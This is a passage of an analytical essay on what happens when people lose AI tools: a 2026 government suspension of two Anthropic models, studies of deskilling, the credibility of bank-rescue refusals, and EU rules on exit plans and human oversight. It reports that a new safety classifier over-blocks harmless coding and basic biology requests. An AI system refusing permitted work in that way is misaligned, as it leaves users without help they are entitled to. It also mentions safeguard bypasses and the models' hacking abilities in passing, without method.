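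At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring it to keep both models from all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The script received a reply at 9:57 pm and, at 9:59 pm, an error message telling him to use Claude Opus 4.8, an older model.

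The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies exporting chips to China, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains, but the breadth of this one had no precedent. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, adds that the department had published three opinions that remote access to software is not an export. The firm did think that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government a factual basis for its concern about foreign intelligence services.

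In *Anthropic's Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 (2026)*, the company agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but said they should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It complained that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Without those details, a proposer has to work out what the approver will accept, which took Anthropic most of three weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

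| | Pentagon | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Time in use before the order | Over a year on classified networks | Three days |
| Notice | Six months | Under five hours |
| Who decided to refuse | The customer | A government department, for every customer |
| Fallback | Rival models after approval, and some work by hand | Older and rival models, immediately |
| Time needed to leave | About seven months | None for most uses |
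| Outcome | Several suppliers in place of one | Fable 5 back after 19 days with stricter safeguards |

### Did the suspension win better terms?

The government's refusal won new safeguards and commitments from Anthropic. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier (a smaller AI system that screens requests) that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic also promised to let the government test important new models and their safeguards before release, to report serious bypasses quickly, and to set aside staff and computing power for joint research.

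Anthropic had good reason to settle. It was losing sales of its best product and preparing to list its shares, and Bove points out that an open fight with the administration could have hindered the listing. Refusal hurt the government much less. As in the second House vote on the bank rescue, the approver, here the government, could ask for more because its refusal also hurt the proposer.

It is unclear how much of this required a shutdown. Anthropic routinely updates its classifiers and would presumably have fixed this flaw anyway. It had also been working with the government on testing for nearly two years, and describes its promises as partly a continuation of that work. Bove judges that the situation after the models returned was much the same as before.

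The flaw may have been minor. Anthropic found that several less capable models could spot the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, could write the same attack code. Those are the company's own tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also says the capabilities in the Amazon report were "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. If so, the government obtained a fix for a problem that users could have recreated with other products throughout the suspension.

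The more lasting gain was probably a warning to other suppliers. On 26 June OpenAI agreed to the government's request to release its next models to a small group of vetted partners first. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) identifies the model as GPT-5.6. OpenAI had just seen a rival lose its best model overnight, so it had an obvious reason to agree. The government could therefore get what it wanted from OpenAI without refusing anything, which is how a credible veto should work in the setter model.

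Users regained access on worse terms. Anthropic says the new classifier flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users found the model weaker after its return and had basic biology questions blocked. CyberScoop expected defensive security work to become even harder. The people who lost access did not negotiate its return, and the negotiators had no strong reason to care about a programmer whose debugging request went to an older model. Christopher Padilla, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, welcomed the settlement but thought the episode showed the dangers of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

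### Who was harmed

The strongest complaint came from Legion LegalTech, a litigation software company with employees in Canada. It sued the government on 23 June, according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm to its business.

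That claim is hard to accept as stated. Fable 5 had been on sale for only three days, Legion's competitors lost it at the same time, and Opus 4.8 was still available. Legion also planned to seek an injunction, which US courts generally grant only to a plaintiff who faces irreparable harm, so its lawyers had to use words like these. Legion may still have suffered a real loss if it had promised customers something only Fable 5 could do.

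Security teams have a better case. *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* (Kelley, 2026) reports that more than 30 people from industry and universities signed a letter asking for the release of the withdrawn technology, partly because vulnerable networks needed patching. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. If that's right, Anthropic's partners had no equal substitute from 12 to 26 June. Some waited longer, and on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for the wider group, including partners abroad. Any flaw they would have found in those weeks stayed open a little longer, but nobody has shown that an attacker used one.

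Almost everyone else fell back on the next-best AI, Opus 4.8. That kept the harm small, but it was possible only because the Commerce Department had named just two models. Opus 4.8 came from the same company as Fable 5, much as Boeing's spare Soyuz seats came from the same manufacturer as NASA's. If the department's letter had covered all of Anthropic's models, customers would have had to switch to a rival that evening, with their prompts, agents and workflows still written for Claude.

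## What people can still do when the AI is taken away

Most people who lost Fable 5 in June switched to another AI model. Some Pentagon staff who lost Claude went back to querying datasets by hand, which was slow. Working by hand was also slow before they had Claude, so this doesn't show that relying on Claude had weakened their ability to work without it.

People can do worse without AI for three reasons. They may be less skilled than they were before they had it. They may be as skilled as ever but look worse compared with a system that keeps improving. Or they may be able to do the work but not want to.

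Only lost skill makes the reversion outcome worse. Under the earlier square-root formula, a better AI can give a proposer as much extra room as lost skill does, but it leaves the approver no worse off than before. If a city's planners can still write a plan by hand but don't want to, the city can get one as good as ever by insisting or paying them more. However, a proposer that expects the planners to resist may not take the city's refusal seriously.

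To detect lost skill, researchers have to compare people's unaided work after using AI with their unaided work before it, or with the unaided work of similar people who never had it. If people do worse without the AI than with it, that shows only that the AI was useful.

### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people recruited online. Everyone practised a series of problems, some people with OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar and the rest without it. The assistant already had the solution to each problem, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The assistant was then removed without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. They could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their answers.

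| | Fractions | Fractions, with a pretest | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| People recruited | 354 | 667 | 201 |
| Test problems solved after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
| Test problems solved by controls | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Test problems skipped after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Test problems skipped by controls | 11% | 7% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the original fractions trial is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people with the AI could pass that check by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 controls but only 6 of the 191 AI users, so more weak solvers probably stayed in the AI group. The repeat trial fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions before the AI appeared. The gap shrank to six points but was still statistically significant.

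About half of the gap in each trial came from problems that people skipped, and the rest came from wrong answers. The skipping suggests that part of the effect was a loss of patience rather than ability, though some people may have skipped problems they couldn't do. In the repeat trial, the difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance.

The loss was concentrated among people who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. In the repeat trial, they made up 61% of the AI group and solved 65% of the test problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the controls. But people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so this comparison can't establish that asking for hints protects them. The 37 people who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, while the controls, who had also worked unaided, solved 77%. These two groups therefore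 probably differed in ability or motivation, even though their pretest scores were similar.

These trials are good evidence that a short session of AI help can make people do worse immediately afterwards. They can't show whether the effect lasts until the next day, or whether months of use would make it larger or smaller. They also don't show that anyone lost a skill, because the controls had just practised several more problems on their own, and part of the gap may be improvement that the AI users missed.

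Other studies have tested people later, with mixed results. Fan's *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews several of them. In Barcaui's experiment with 120 people, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. But Contractor and Reyes found that access to an assistant raised unaided test scores, and that most of the gain remained after a week. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also found no harm when participants answered questions without AI straight after an assisted task. The questions were about that same task, though, so they didn't test whether participants could do a new one.

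### Skills that people never learn

A fallback can also weaken because new staff never learn to do the work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library they hadn't used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where Shen and Tamkin did the research, reports that the developers with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those without it averaged 67%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code. AI users finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Shen and Tamkin think the developers without AI learned more about errors because they ran into more of them and had to fix them.

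An approver who can't find errors will struggle both to write her own alternative and to judge the plan in front of her.

Among the developers who used AI, the seven who asked it only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had it write everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and again people chose for themselves how to use the AI. The quiz also came minutes after the tasks, so it may not predict what the developers would know after a month of using Trio at work.

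### Experienced doctors

Colonoscopy provides a test of skills that people already have. Doctors use it to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it only on some days.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 doctors did without AI in the three months before and after AI was introduced. Each doctor had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

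But the doctors' working conditions changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 before the AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the doctors might have found less because they were busier or more tired. He also doubted that doctors with over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

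*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) also lists the objection that two other measures of the doctors' work didn't fall significantly. This is only partly convincing, because the average number of adenomas found per colonoscopy fell by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas, which are more dangerous, didn't change.

The results from days when the AI was on are harder to explain by lost skill alone. On those days the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, compared with 28.4% before they had any AI. Something else had probably changed too, unless the AI made up for only part of the lost skill. But the difference between those two figures could be due to chance.

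A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect and not found it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They measured the share of patients in whom a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm. Comparing the three periods makes it possible to distinguish a loss of skill from the loss of the AI's help.

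| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Experienced doctors did about as well after the AI was taken away as they had before using it. Less experienced doctors improved while they had the AI, and their average stayed somewhat higher after they lost it. But the three who had found polyps least often before the AI did few colonoscopies afterwards, which raised that average. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors, almost no gain remained.

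The Norwegian results don't rule out a loss of skill among experienced doctors. Allowing for chance, their detection rate could have fallen by roughly five points, close to the Polish figure. They also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it. Another explanation, from Pedersen and colleagues, is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Any loss might therefore be temporary.

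If so, a refusal would be hardest at the start, before people were back in practice. An approver could wait for their skills to return only if the deadline were at least a few months away.

Three doctors who worked on the Polish study later wrote, in reply to letters in the same journal, that it was meant to generate hypotheses, not settle the question. In one of those letters, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that people naturally practise a task less when a tool does it reliably, and turn their attention to other tasks. They considered this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills it would need when the tool fails.

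### Working without ChatGPT

*Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) asked ten heavy users of AI chatbots in South Korea to do without them for four working days and keep a diary. Six were students, and the others included a junior developer and a private English teacher.

All ten participants felt that relying on AI had held back their skills, but their diaries describe different problems. One student stopped polishing her English emails to her professor and put other tasks off until the study was over. Others found it tedious to think up search terms for Google, which they had once used without trouble. The developer described himself as someone "who can't even catch a bug". Another student said she had never done a coding assignment without ChatGPT and had little wish to learn. Several participants also understood their work better without AI and felt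 more pride in it.

Oh and colleagues decline to call any of this skill loss. They argue that people had arranged their work around instant help, much as they might around a car. That seems a fair explanation of the delays and the complaints about Google, but less so of the student who had never learned to code alone. The study didn't test what participants could do before they used AI, so the diaries can't show whether they lost skills.

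A much larger case comes from Italy, where the data protection authority blocked ChatGPT on 1 April 2023 over privacy concerns. Access returned about four weeks later. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub to compare software developers in Italy with those in Austria, France and Spain. Over the first four working days, experienced Italian developers' overall output barely changed, though they did slightly less routine work. Less experienced developers did more. On the first two working days they were about 10% more likely to produce any output, perhaps because ChatGPT's mistakes had been slowing them down.

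Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found a larger effect over the whole ban. Comparing Italian developers with those in France and Portugal, they estimated that losing ChatGPT cut productivity by 6.4%. Novices lost the most, the opposite of what Kreitmeir and Raschky found. Bonabi and colleagues argue that four days is too short to capture how ChatGPT affects software projects, because these go through repeated rounds of design, coding and testing. Their longer window probably gives a better estimate of the ban's effect on productivity, but the shorter one shows that work didn't stop when developers lost the tool.

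Even a loss of 6.4% is modest, but Italy's ban was an easy test. ChatGPT had been available for only four months, so developers had little time to forget how to work without it. They could also use GitHub Copilot, another AI coding tool, or get round the ban by disguising their location. The ban is therefore weak evidence about people who have relied on much better systems for years.

### Developers who would rather not

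METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered unwillingness to work without AI while trying to measure how AI affects developers' speed. In early 2025 it had found that AI made experienced open-source developers about 19% slower. That August it began a new experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the earlier study. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one.

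More developers now declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI. Another compared working the old way to "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to Uber.

METR's data therefore left out many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR estimated that AI now made returning developers 18% faster and new recruits 4% faster. Neither estimate is clearly different from zero, but METR thinks the real gains were probably larger.

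The developers' reluctance doesn't show that they had lost skill. They had a median of ten years' experience, and one reported not submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Even a very good developer might avoid such a task. METR had also cut its pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. An employer that needed work done without AI could presumably get more of it by paying more.

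Any study that asks volunteers to give up AI may miss the people least able to work without it. The student in Oh and colleagues' study who had never coded alone said she wouldn't have joined if she had had a coding assignment that week.

### Keeping skills alive

The best evidence on preserving skill comes from a trial by Bastani and colleagues, described by Fan, that varied the help AI gave to about 1,000 high-school maths students. Compared with students who had no AI, those with ordinary access to GPT-4 did 48% better on practice problems but 17% worse on a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions improved practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the exam as the students who had no AI. This comparison is much more reliable than the one in Liu and colleagues' trial, because these students didn't choose which kind of help they got, whereas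 the people in Liu's trial chose to ask for hints.

According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), guarded help such as hints has kept people from getting worse at working alone but hasn't yet made them better at it than they would have been with no AI. In another trial that Fan reviews, students who got only prompts to reflect on their work were much less likely to revise it than students who got direct advice.

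It may work better to reverse the roles, so that people do the work and the AI evaluates it. Fan also reports a trial in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved substantially. In a city, planners would write the plan and the AI would criticise it.

Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, but they offer no data on whether it works. In the Polish study, doctors did almost half of their colonoscopies without AI after the system arrived, so if they did lose skill, frequent unaided work was not enough to prevent it. Deliberate training might do more than routine work, but nobody in these studies tested that.

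Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to measure performance with and without AI separately. This is good advice for any approver, because how well she works with AI is a poor guide to how well she could work without it. In the logic-puzzle experiment in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people later did worse alone than their results with AI suggested. Oh and colleagues' participants also underestimated how long their work would take without AI.

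Keeping workers in practice also costs money. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) models a firm that must decide which workers to keep involved in a job that AI already does better than they do. Involving them reduces output now but builds their skill.

Suppose a team produces 100 units of work a day with AI and 60 without it. If it works without AI one day in ten, it loses 1,040 units over a year of 260 working days. Suppose this practice keeps the team's unaided output at 60 units a day, when it would otherwise fall to 30. The team then produces 30 more units on each day that the AI is unavailable, so the practice makes up for the lost output only if outages total about 35 days a year.

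Few employers would expect that many. But a supplier that has no rival and knows what the team can do alone can charge up to 70 a day when the fallback is 30, and only up to 40 when it is 60. The difference comes to about 7,000 over the 234 days a year when the team uses the AI. An employer that treats practice only as insurance against outages may therefore do too little of it.

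## Bank rescues: why governments break promises to refuse

An employer whose staff stay practised at doing the work themselves could manage without its AI supplier, but the supplier will charge less only if it believes the employer would leave. Governments have a similar problem convincing large banks that they would refuse a rescue. A failing bank in effect proposes that the public cover its losses. If the government refuses, the result may be a financial panic. Governments often say in advance that they will refuse, but they often pay when the crisis comes.

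### A promise that stops making sense

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), Kydland and Prescott explained how a sensible government can end up breaking a sensible promise. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses on a certain flood plain, so the government announces that it will never build levees there. If people believed this, they would live elsewhere. But they know that the government will want to protect the houses once they exist, so they build there anyway, and the government pays for the levees.

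Kydland and Prescott call a policy *consistent* if, at every moment, it is the best choice given what people have already done and given that policymakers will choose the same way in future. The best plan to announce beforehand often fails this test. Suppose people make a decision x now, and the government sets a policy p later. People look ahead, so x depends on the p they expect. The best p to announce in advance satisfies

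**direct benefit of a small change in p + (effect of that change on x × what the effect is worth) = 0.**

By the time the government sets p, people have already chosen x, so the second term drops out and a different p looks best. The two policies are the same only if the second term was already zero before people chose x.

Kydland and Prescott stress that short-sightedness isn't the cause, because their policymaker takes the whole future into account. Stokey (2003) points out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the problem arises even in a society of identical households, so it doesn't require conflicting interests either.

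Suppose a bank collapse costs the country 50 and a rescue costs 20. If banks believe the government will refuse to rescue them, they are careful, and the chance of a crisis in any year is 5%. If they expect a rescue, they take more risk, and the chance rises to 20%. The expected cost per year is the chance of a crisis times the cost of the government's response.

| | Government refuses | Government rescues |
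|---|---|---|
| Banks expect a refusal | 2.5 | 1 |
| Banks expect a rescue | 10 | 4 |

A government that could commit in advance would choose to refuse rescues, because keeping that promise costs 2.5 a year, while regularly rescuing banks costs 4. But once a crisis has started, a rescue costs 20 and a collapse costs 50, so the government rescues the banks. Banks can predict this, and the country ends up paying 4 a year. The government would do best, at a cost of 1, if it convinced banks that it would refuse and then rescued them anyway, so banks have good reason to doubt a promise to refuse.

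A government might refuse one rescue so that banks believe its later promises to refuse. That would cost an extra 30 in the current crisis. Even if every bank believed its promises from then on, the government would save only 1.5 a year. The refusal would therefore take 20 years to pay for itself, longer than most finance ministers expect to be in office.

### The case for rescuing

Sometimes the government should not have promised to refuse. With these chances of a crisis, refusing is the better policy only if a collapse costs less than four times as much as a rescue. If a collapse cost 100, keeping the promise would cost 5 a year on average, compared with 4 for rescues. Rescues would also be better if expecting them raised the chance of a crisis only from 5% to 8%, because they would then cost an average of 1.6 a year.

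The Financial Stability Board's *Evaluation of the Effects of Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms* (2021) explains why a large bank's collapse can be so expensive. According to the board, which coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions, a large bank in a disorderly bankruptcy may have to sell its assets at fire-sale prices, long lawsuits follow, and losses may spread to other institutions. Many of the people hurt would have had no say in the risks the bank took.

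The case against rescues is that they encourage those risks. If creditors expect the government to repay them, they lend cheaply to a reckless bank, and its shareholders keep the profits when the gambles succeed. Economists call this *moral hazard*. The Financial Stability Board acknowledges that nobody can observe it directly, so the example's jump from 5% to 20% would be the hardest number to estimate in practice.

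### From Continental Illinois to AIG

Continental Illinois was the seventh-largest bank in the United States when it suffered a run in May 1984. Deposit insurance covered only $100,000 per depositor, but regulators promised to protect all of the bank's depositors and general creditors, and the government's deposit insurer later took control of the bank. Shareholders lost nearly everything and senior managers lost their jobs, but the rescue rewarded people who had lent the bank money without worrying about its loans. That September the Comptroller of the Currency, who supervised national banks, told Congress that regulators would not let the eleven largest banks fail. Congressman Stewart McKinney replied that the country now had a new kind of bank, "too big to fail".

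In March 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, lent about $29 billion to help JPMorgan Chase buy Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank. Creditors of Lehman Brothers, which was larger, therefore had reason to expect help too. Lehman got no rescue and went bankrupt on 15 September. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to AIG, an insurer that had guaranteed huge amounts of debt held by other financial firms. The House of Representatives also gave way quickly, approving the wider bank rescue four days after rejecting it.

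Officials later said they had no legal way to save Lehman because it lacked good enough collateral for a loan. Critics dispute this, but if the officials were right, the government wasn't keeping a promise when it let Lehman go bankrupt. The bankruptcy was probably closer to the most expensive case in the table, in which firms take risks because they expect a rescue and then don't get one. The panic that followed is therefore weak evidence of the cost of a refusal that everybody expected and prepared for.

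The US government eventually reported a profit of about $23 billion on its rescue of AIG, but that figure doesn't account for any risks that other firms took afterwards because they expected to be rescued too.

### Taking the same risks on purpose

Even a small bank can be hard to refuse when many others are in trouble too. Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, studied rescue tools that can't be targeted at individual banks. For example, a central bank can help struggling banks by cutting interest rates, but the cut affects the whole economy. Some of the harm it does is much the same whether it saves two banks or twenty, so it's worthwhile only when many banks are in trouble.

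Suppose a rescue of this kind costs 30 however many banks it saves, and each failed bank costs the country 10. The government will let two banks fail, but it will rescue five. A bank can therefore count on help if it takes the same big risk as four others, but could be ruined if it takes that risk alone. "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," Farhi and Tirole write. When banks in their model can choose how closely their risks match, they make them match as closely as possible. Textbook finance predicts roughly the opposite, that a firm will try to do well when others do badly.

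In Farhi and Tirole's model, it helps to make banks hold more cash-like assets or to limit their short-term debt. If these rules are expensive to enforce, regulators should apply them to the banks they would be most tempted to rescue. Splitting large banks into small ones doesn't help, because the small banks can still all fail together.

Farhi and Tirole also describe two papers by Acharya and Yorulmazer that reach a similar result through a different mechanism. If one of two banks fails, the survivor can profit by buying it, but if both fail, the government saves both. Banks that value the guarantee of rescue more than the chance of a bargain will make the same investments. Helping healthy banks take over failed ones is better than rescuing the failed banks directly, because it gives each bank a reason to survive when others fail.

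Banks had risks in common before 2008. Many had promised to support off-balance-sheet funds that borrowed for less than a month on average. In January 2007 this borrowing equaled 77% of Citibank's equity and 201% of the equity of ABN Amro, a Dutch bank. These figures fit the theory, but they can't show that the banks were counting on a joint rescue. Farhi and Tirole note that banks were also exploiting loopholes in capital rules, which would have led them into the same investments anyway.

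### Making failure survivable

After 2008, regulators tried to make it easier for governments to refuse rescues. Before then, according to the Financial Stability Board, a government with a failing bank had to choose between spending public money and allowing a disorderly bankruptcy. *Resolution* is a third option, in which an authority takes control of the bank, keeps its essential services running and makes shareholders and creditors bear the losses. Authorities and banks now prepare plans for doing this at short notice. In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required large banks to write plans for their own failure.

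Large banks must also issue *bail-in debt*, meaning bonds that an authority can write off or turn into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by deposits of 80, bail-in bonds of 12 and shareholders' equity of 8. It loses 10. This wipes out the shareholders, and the authority turns the bonds into shares. The bank now has assets of 90 and deposits of 80, so the former bondholders own equity worth 10. The depositors lose nothing, the bank stays open, and taxpayers don't pay for the loss.

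These reforms change behaviour only if they make letting a bank fail cheaper than rescuing it. In the earlier example, a failure costs 50 and a rescue costs 20. If the reforms cut the cost of a failure to 15, the government would refuse to rescue the bank. Banks would know this and behave carefully, and the expected cost would fall from 4 a year to 0.75. If the reforms cut the cost of a failure only to 25, the government would still rescue the bank, banks would still expect it to, and the expected cost would stay at 4.

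Investors' behaviour offers some evidence on whether the reforms have done this, because they lend more cheaply to a bank they expect a government to rescue. The Financial Stability Board found that large banks' advantage in borrowing costs had fallen since 2012 but was still at least as big as before the crisis. Nine of the twelve earlier studies it compared found a larger advantage after the crisis than before. A typical estimate of the increase was about 0.2 percentage points, which would save a bank $200 million a year on $100 billion of debt.

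Part of this advantage comes from factors unrelated to rescues, such as large banks being more diversified and their bonds being easier to trade. Prices from before 2007 are also a poor benchmark, because investors were underestimating risk at the time. But the advantage tends to be larger where governments have less debt, as it should be if investors expect rescues from governments that can afford them.

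Comparisons within banking groups are more encouraging. In many groups, a resolution would impose losses on the parent company's bondholders while the subsidiary that runs the bank kept operating. Since 2014, insuring the parent's debt against default has become more expensive than insuring the subsidiary's. The group's general health can't easily explain the gap, since it affects both companies, so investors seem to have started taking bail-in seriously.

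When it announced these results, the Financial Stability Board (2021) said that investors seemed to view the reforms as credible. It would have been safer to say that investors saw them as more credible than in 2011. The pandemic didn't test whether authorities would let a large bank fail, because governments and central banks supported the whole economy on an unprecedented scale. The Financial Services Forum, a trade group for the largest US banks, nevertheless called it the first real test of the reforms and said that banks had performed exceptionally well. Between 2016 and the evaluation, authorities put three large domestic banks through resolution, but no global ones. They also used public money to support other banks, including Monte dei Paschi in Italy and Nord/LB in Germany.

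### Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse

On 9 March 2023 depositors withdrew $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, and asked for about $100 billion more the next day. Regulators then closed the bank. On Sunday morning the US Treasury Secretary, Janet Yellen, said the government would not bail out the bank's owners and investors as it had bailed out others in 2008. That evening regulators guaranteed all of the bank's deposits, although more than 90% by value were above the insurance limit.

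Strictly speaking, Yellen kept her word, because the guarantee didn't cover shareholders or bondholders. But large depositors are creditors too, and the limit on deposit insurance had implied that they could lose money. The bank wasn't on the list of global systemically important banks, whose failure regulators think could damage the world's financial system. But regulators feared runs on other banks, many of which also held bonds that had lost value as interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve offered any eligible bank loans against such bonds, up to their full face value. This was the kind of untargeted help that Farhi and Tirole described, though nothing suggests that banks had bought the bonds in the hope of being rescued together.

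Credit Suisse was a better test of the reforms because it was on the global list and had bail-in debt and a resolution plan. When its customers pulled out their money that same month, the Swiss authorities had the plan ready but didn't use it. On 19 March they arranged for UBS, the other big Swiss bank, to buy Credit Suisse for 3 billion francs. The central bank offered up to 200 billion francs in extra loans, half of them guaranteed by the government, and the government agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses. The regulator wrote off about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds but left tens of billions of francs of other bail-in debt untouched.

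The Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said a few days later that following the plan would have been legally possible but would have done considerable economic damage. Her explanation suggests a problem with any untried fallback. Suppose the authorities thought resolution had a 70% chance of costing 15 and a 30% chance of costing 60. Its expected cost would be 28.5, so they would prefer a rescue costing 20, even though resolution would probably be cheaper.

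The reforms still did some good. Bondholders bore a large loss, and shareholders, who would probably have got nothing in a resolution, accepted less than half the bank's market value two days earlier. The government guarantees had cost taxpayers nothing when UBS gave them up in August. The sale also followed Acharya and Yorulmazer's advice to help a healthy bank take over a failing one. But it left Switzerland with a single giant bank whose assets were about twice the country's annual output, so the next refusal will be harder. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had no legal basis for writing off the bonds. The regulator said it would appeal.

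### A duty to be able to leave

European law now applies a similar idea to technology. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since 17 January 2025 to banks, insurers and many other financial firms, including credit rating agencies and crowdfunding services (Osborne Clarke, 2025). A bank that used a supplier's AI system for credit decisions would probably have to comply with DORA's rules on suppliers.

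When a supplier's technology supports a critical or important function, the firm must be able to end the contract without disrupting its business or harming its service to clients. According to the text reproduced by Springlex (2022), the firm needs a documented and "sufficiently tested" exit plan. It must also identify alternatives and work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or back in-house. Orbiq's *DORA Exit Strategy & Exit Plan Template* (2026) adds that the contract must oblige the supplier to keep providing the service during an adequate transition period. Unlike Fable 5's users, the Pentagon had such a period when it left Claude.

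This comes close to requiring a working fallback. A firm needn't keep a second supplier running, but must be able to show it could move to one. Many firms can't yet do so, according to RegTech Analyst's *How DORA redefines ICT exit planning for financial firms*. DORA sets no single deadline for completing an exit. Legal teams often finish their part early and leave operations staff with an unworkable timetable.

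A plan for an orderly change of suppliers over twelve months does not help during a sudden outage, which is why DORA also requires contingency measures. Lalone and Watson, two lawyers who advise on DORA, describe how a faulty configuration change caused widespread disruption at Microsoft's cloud service, Azure.

Exit plans may be weakest when everyone needs them at once. In November 2025, supervisors used financial firms' records of their contracts to decide which technology suppliers were critical, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* reports that there are 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. One bank could probably move from Amazon to Microsoft in an orderly way. If hundreds tried in the same month, Microsoft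 might not have the capacity or the engineers, however well each bank had tested its plan. Supervisors now oversee the 19 suppliers directly, much as Farhi and Tirole recommend concentrating supervision on the institutions that governments would find hardest to let fail.

### A right to press stop

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring or policing. People overseeing such a system must be able to ignore, override or reverse its output, and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or something similar. They must also be able to understand its limitations and stay alert to their own tendency to rely on it too much. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text.

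None of this applies yet. Most of the high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. The amending law, published on EUR-Lex, moves them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, one reason was to give companies time to get the technical standards and guidelines they need to comply. Systems in use by those dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

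| | DORA's exit rules | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| In force for users now? | Yes, since January 2025 | No, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Who has the main duty | The financial firm that buys the service | The company that supplies the AI system |
| What people must be able to do | Leave the supplier without disruption | Ignore, override, reverse or stop the system |
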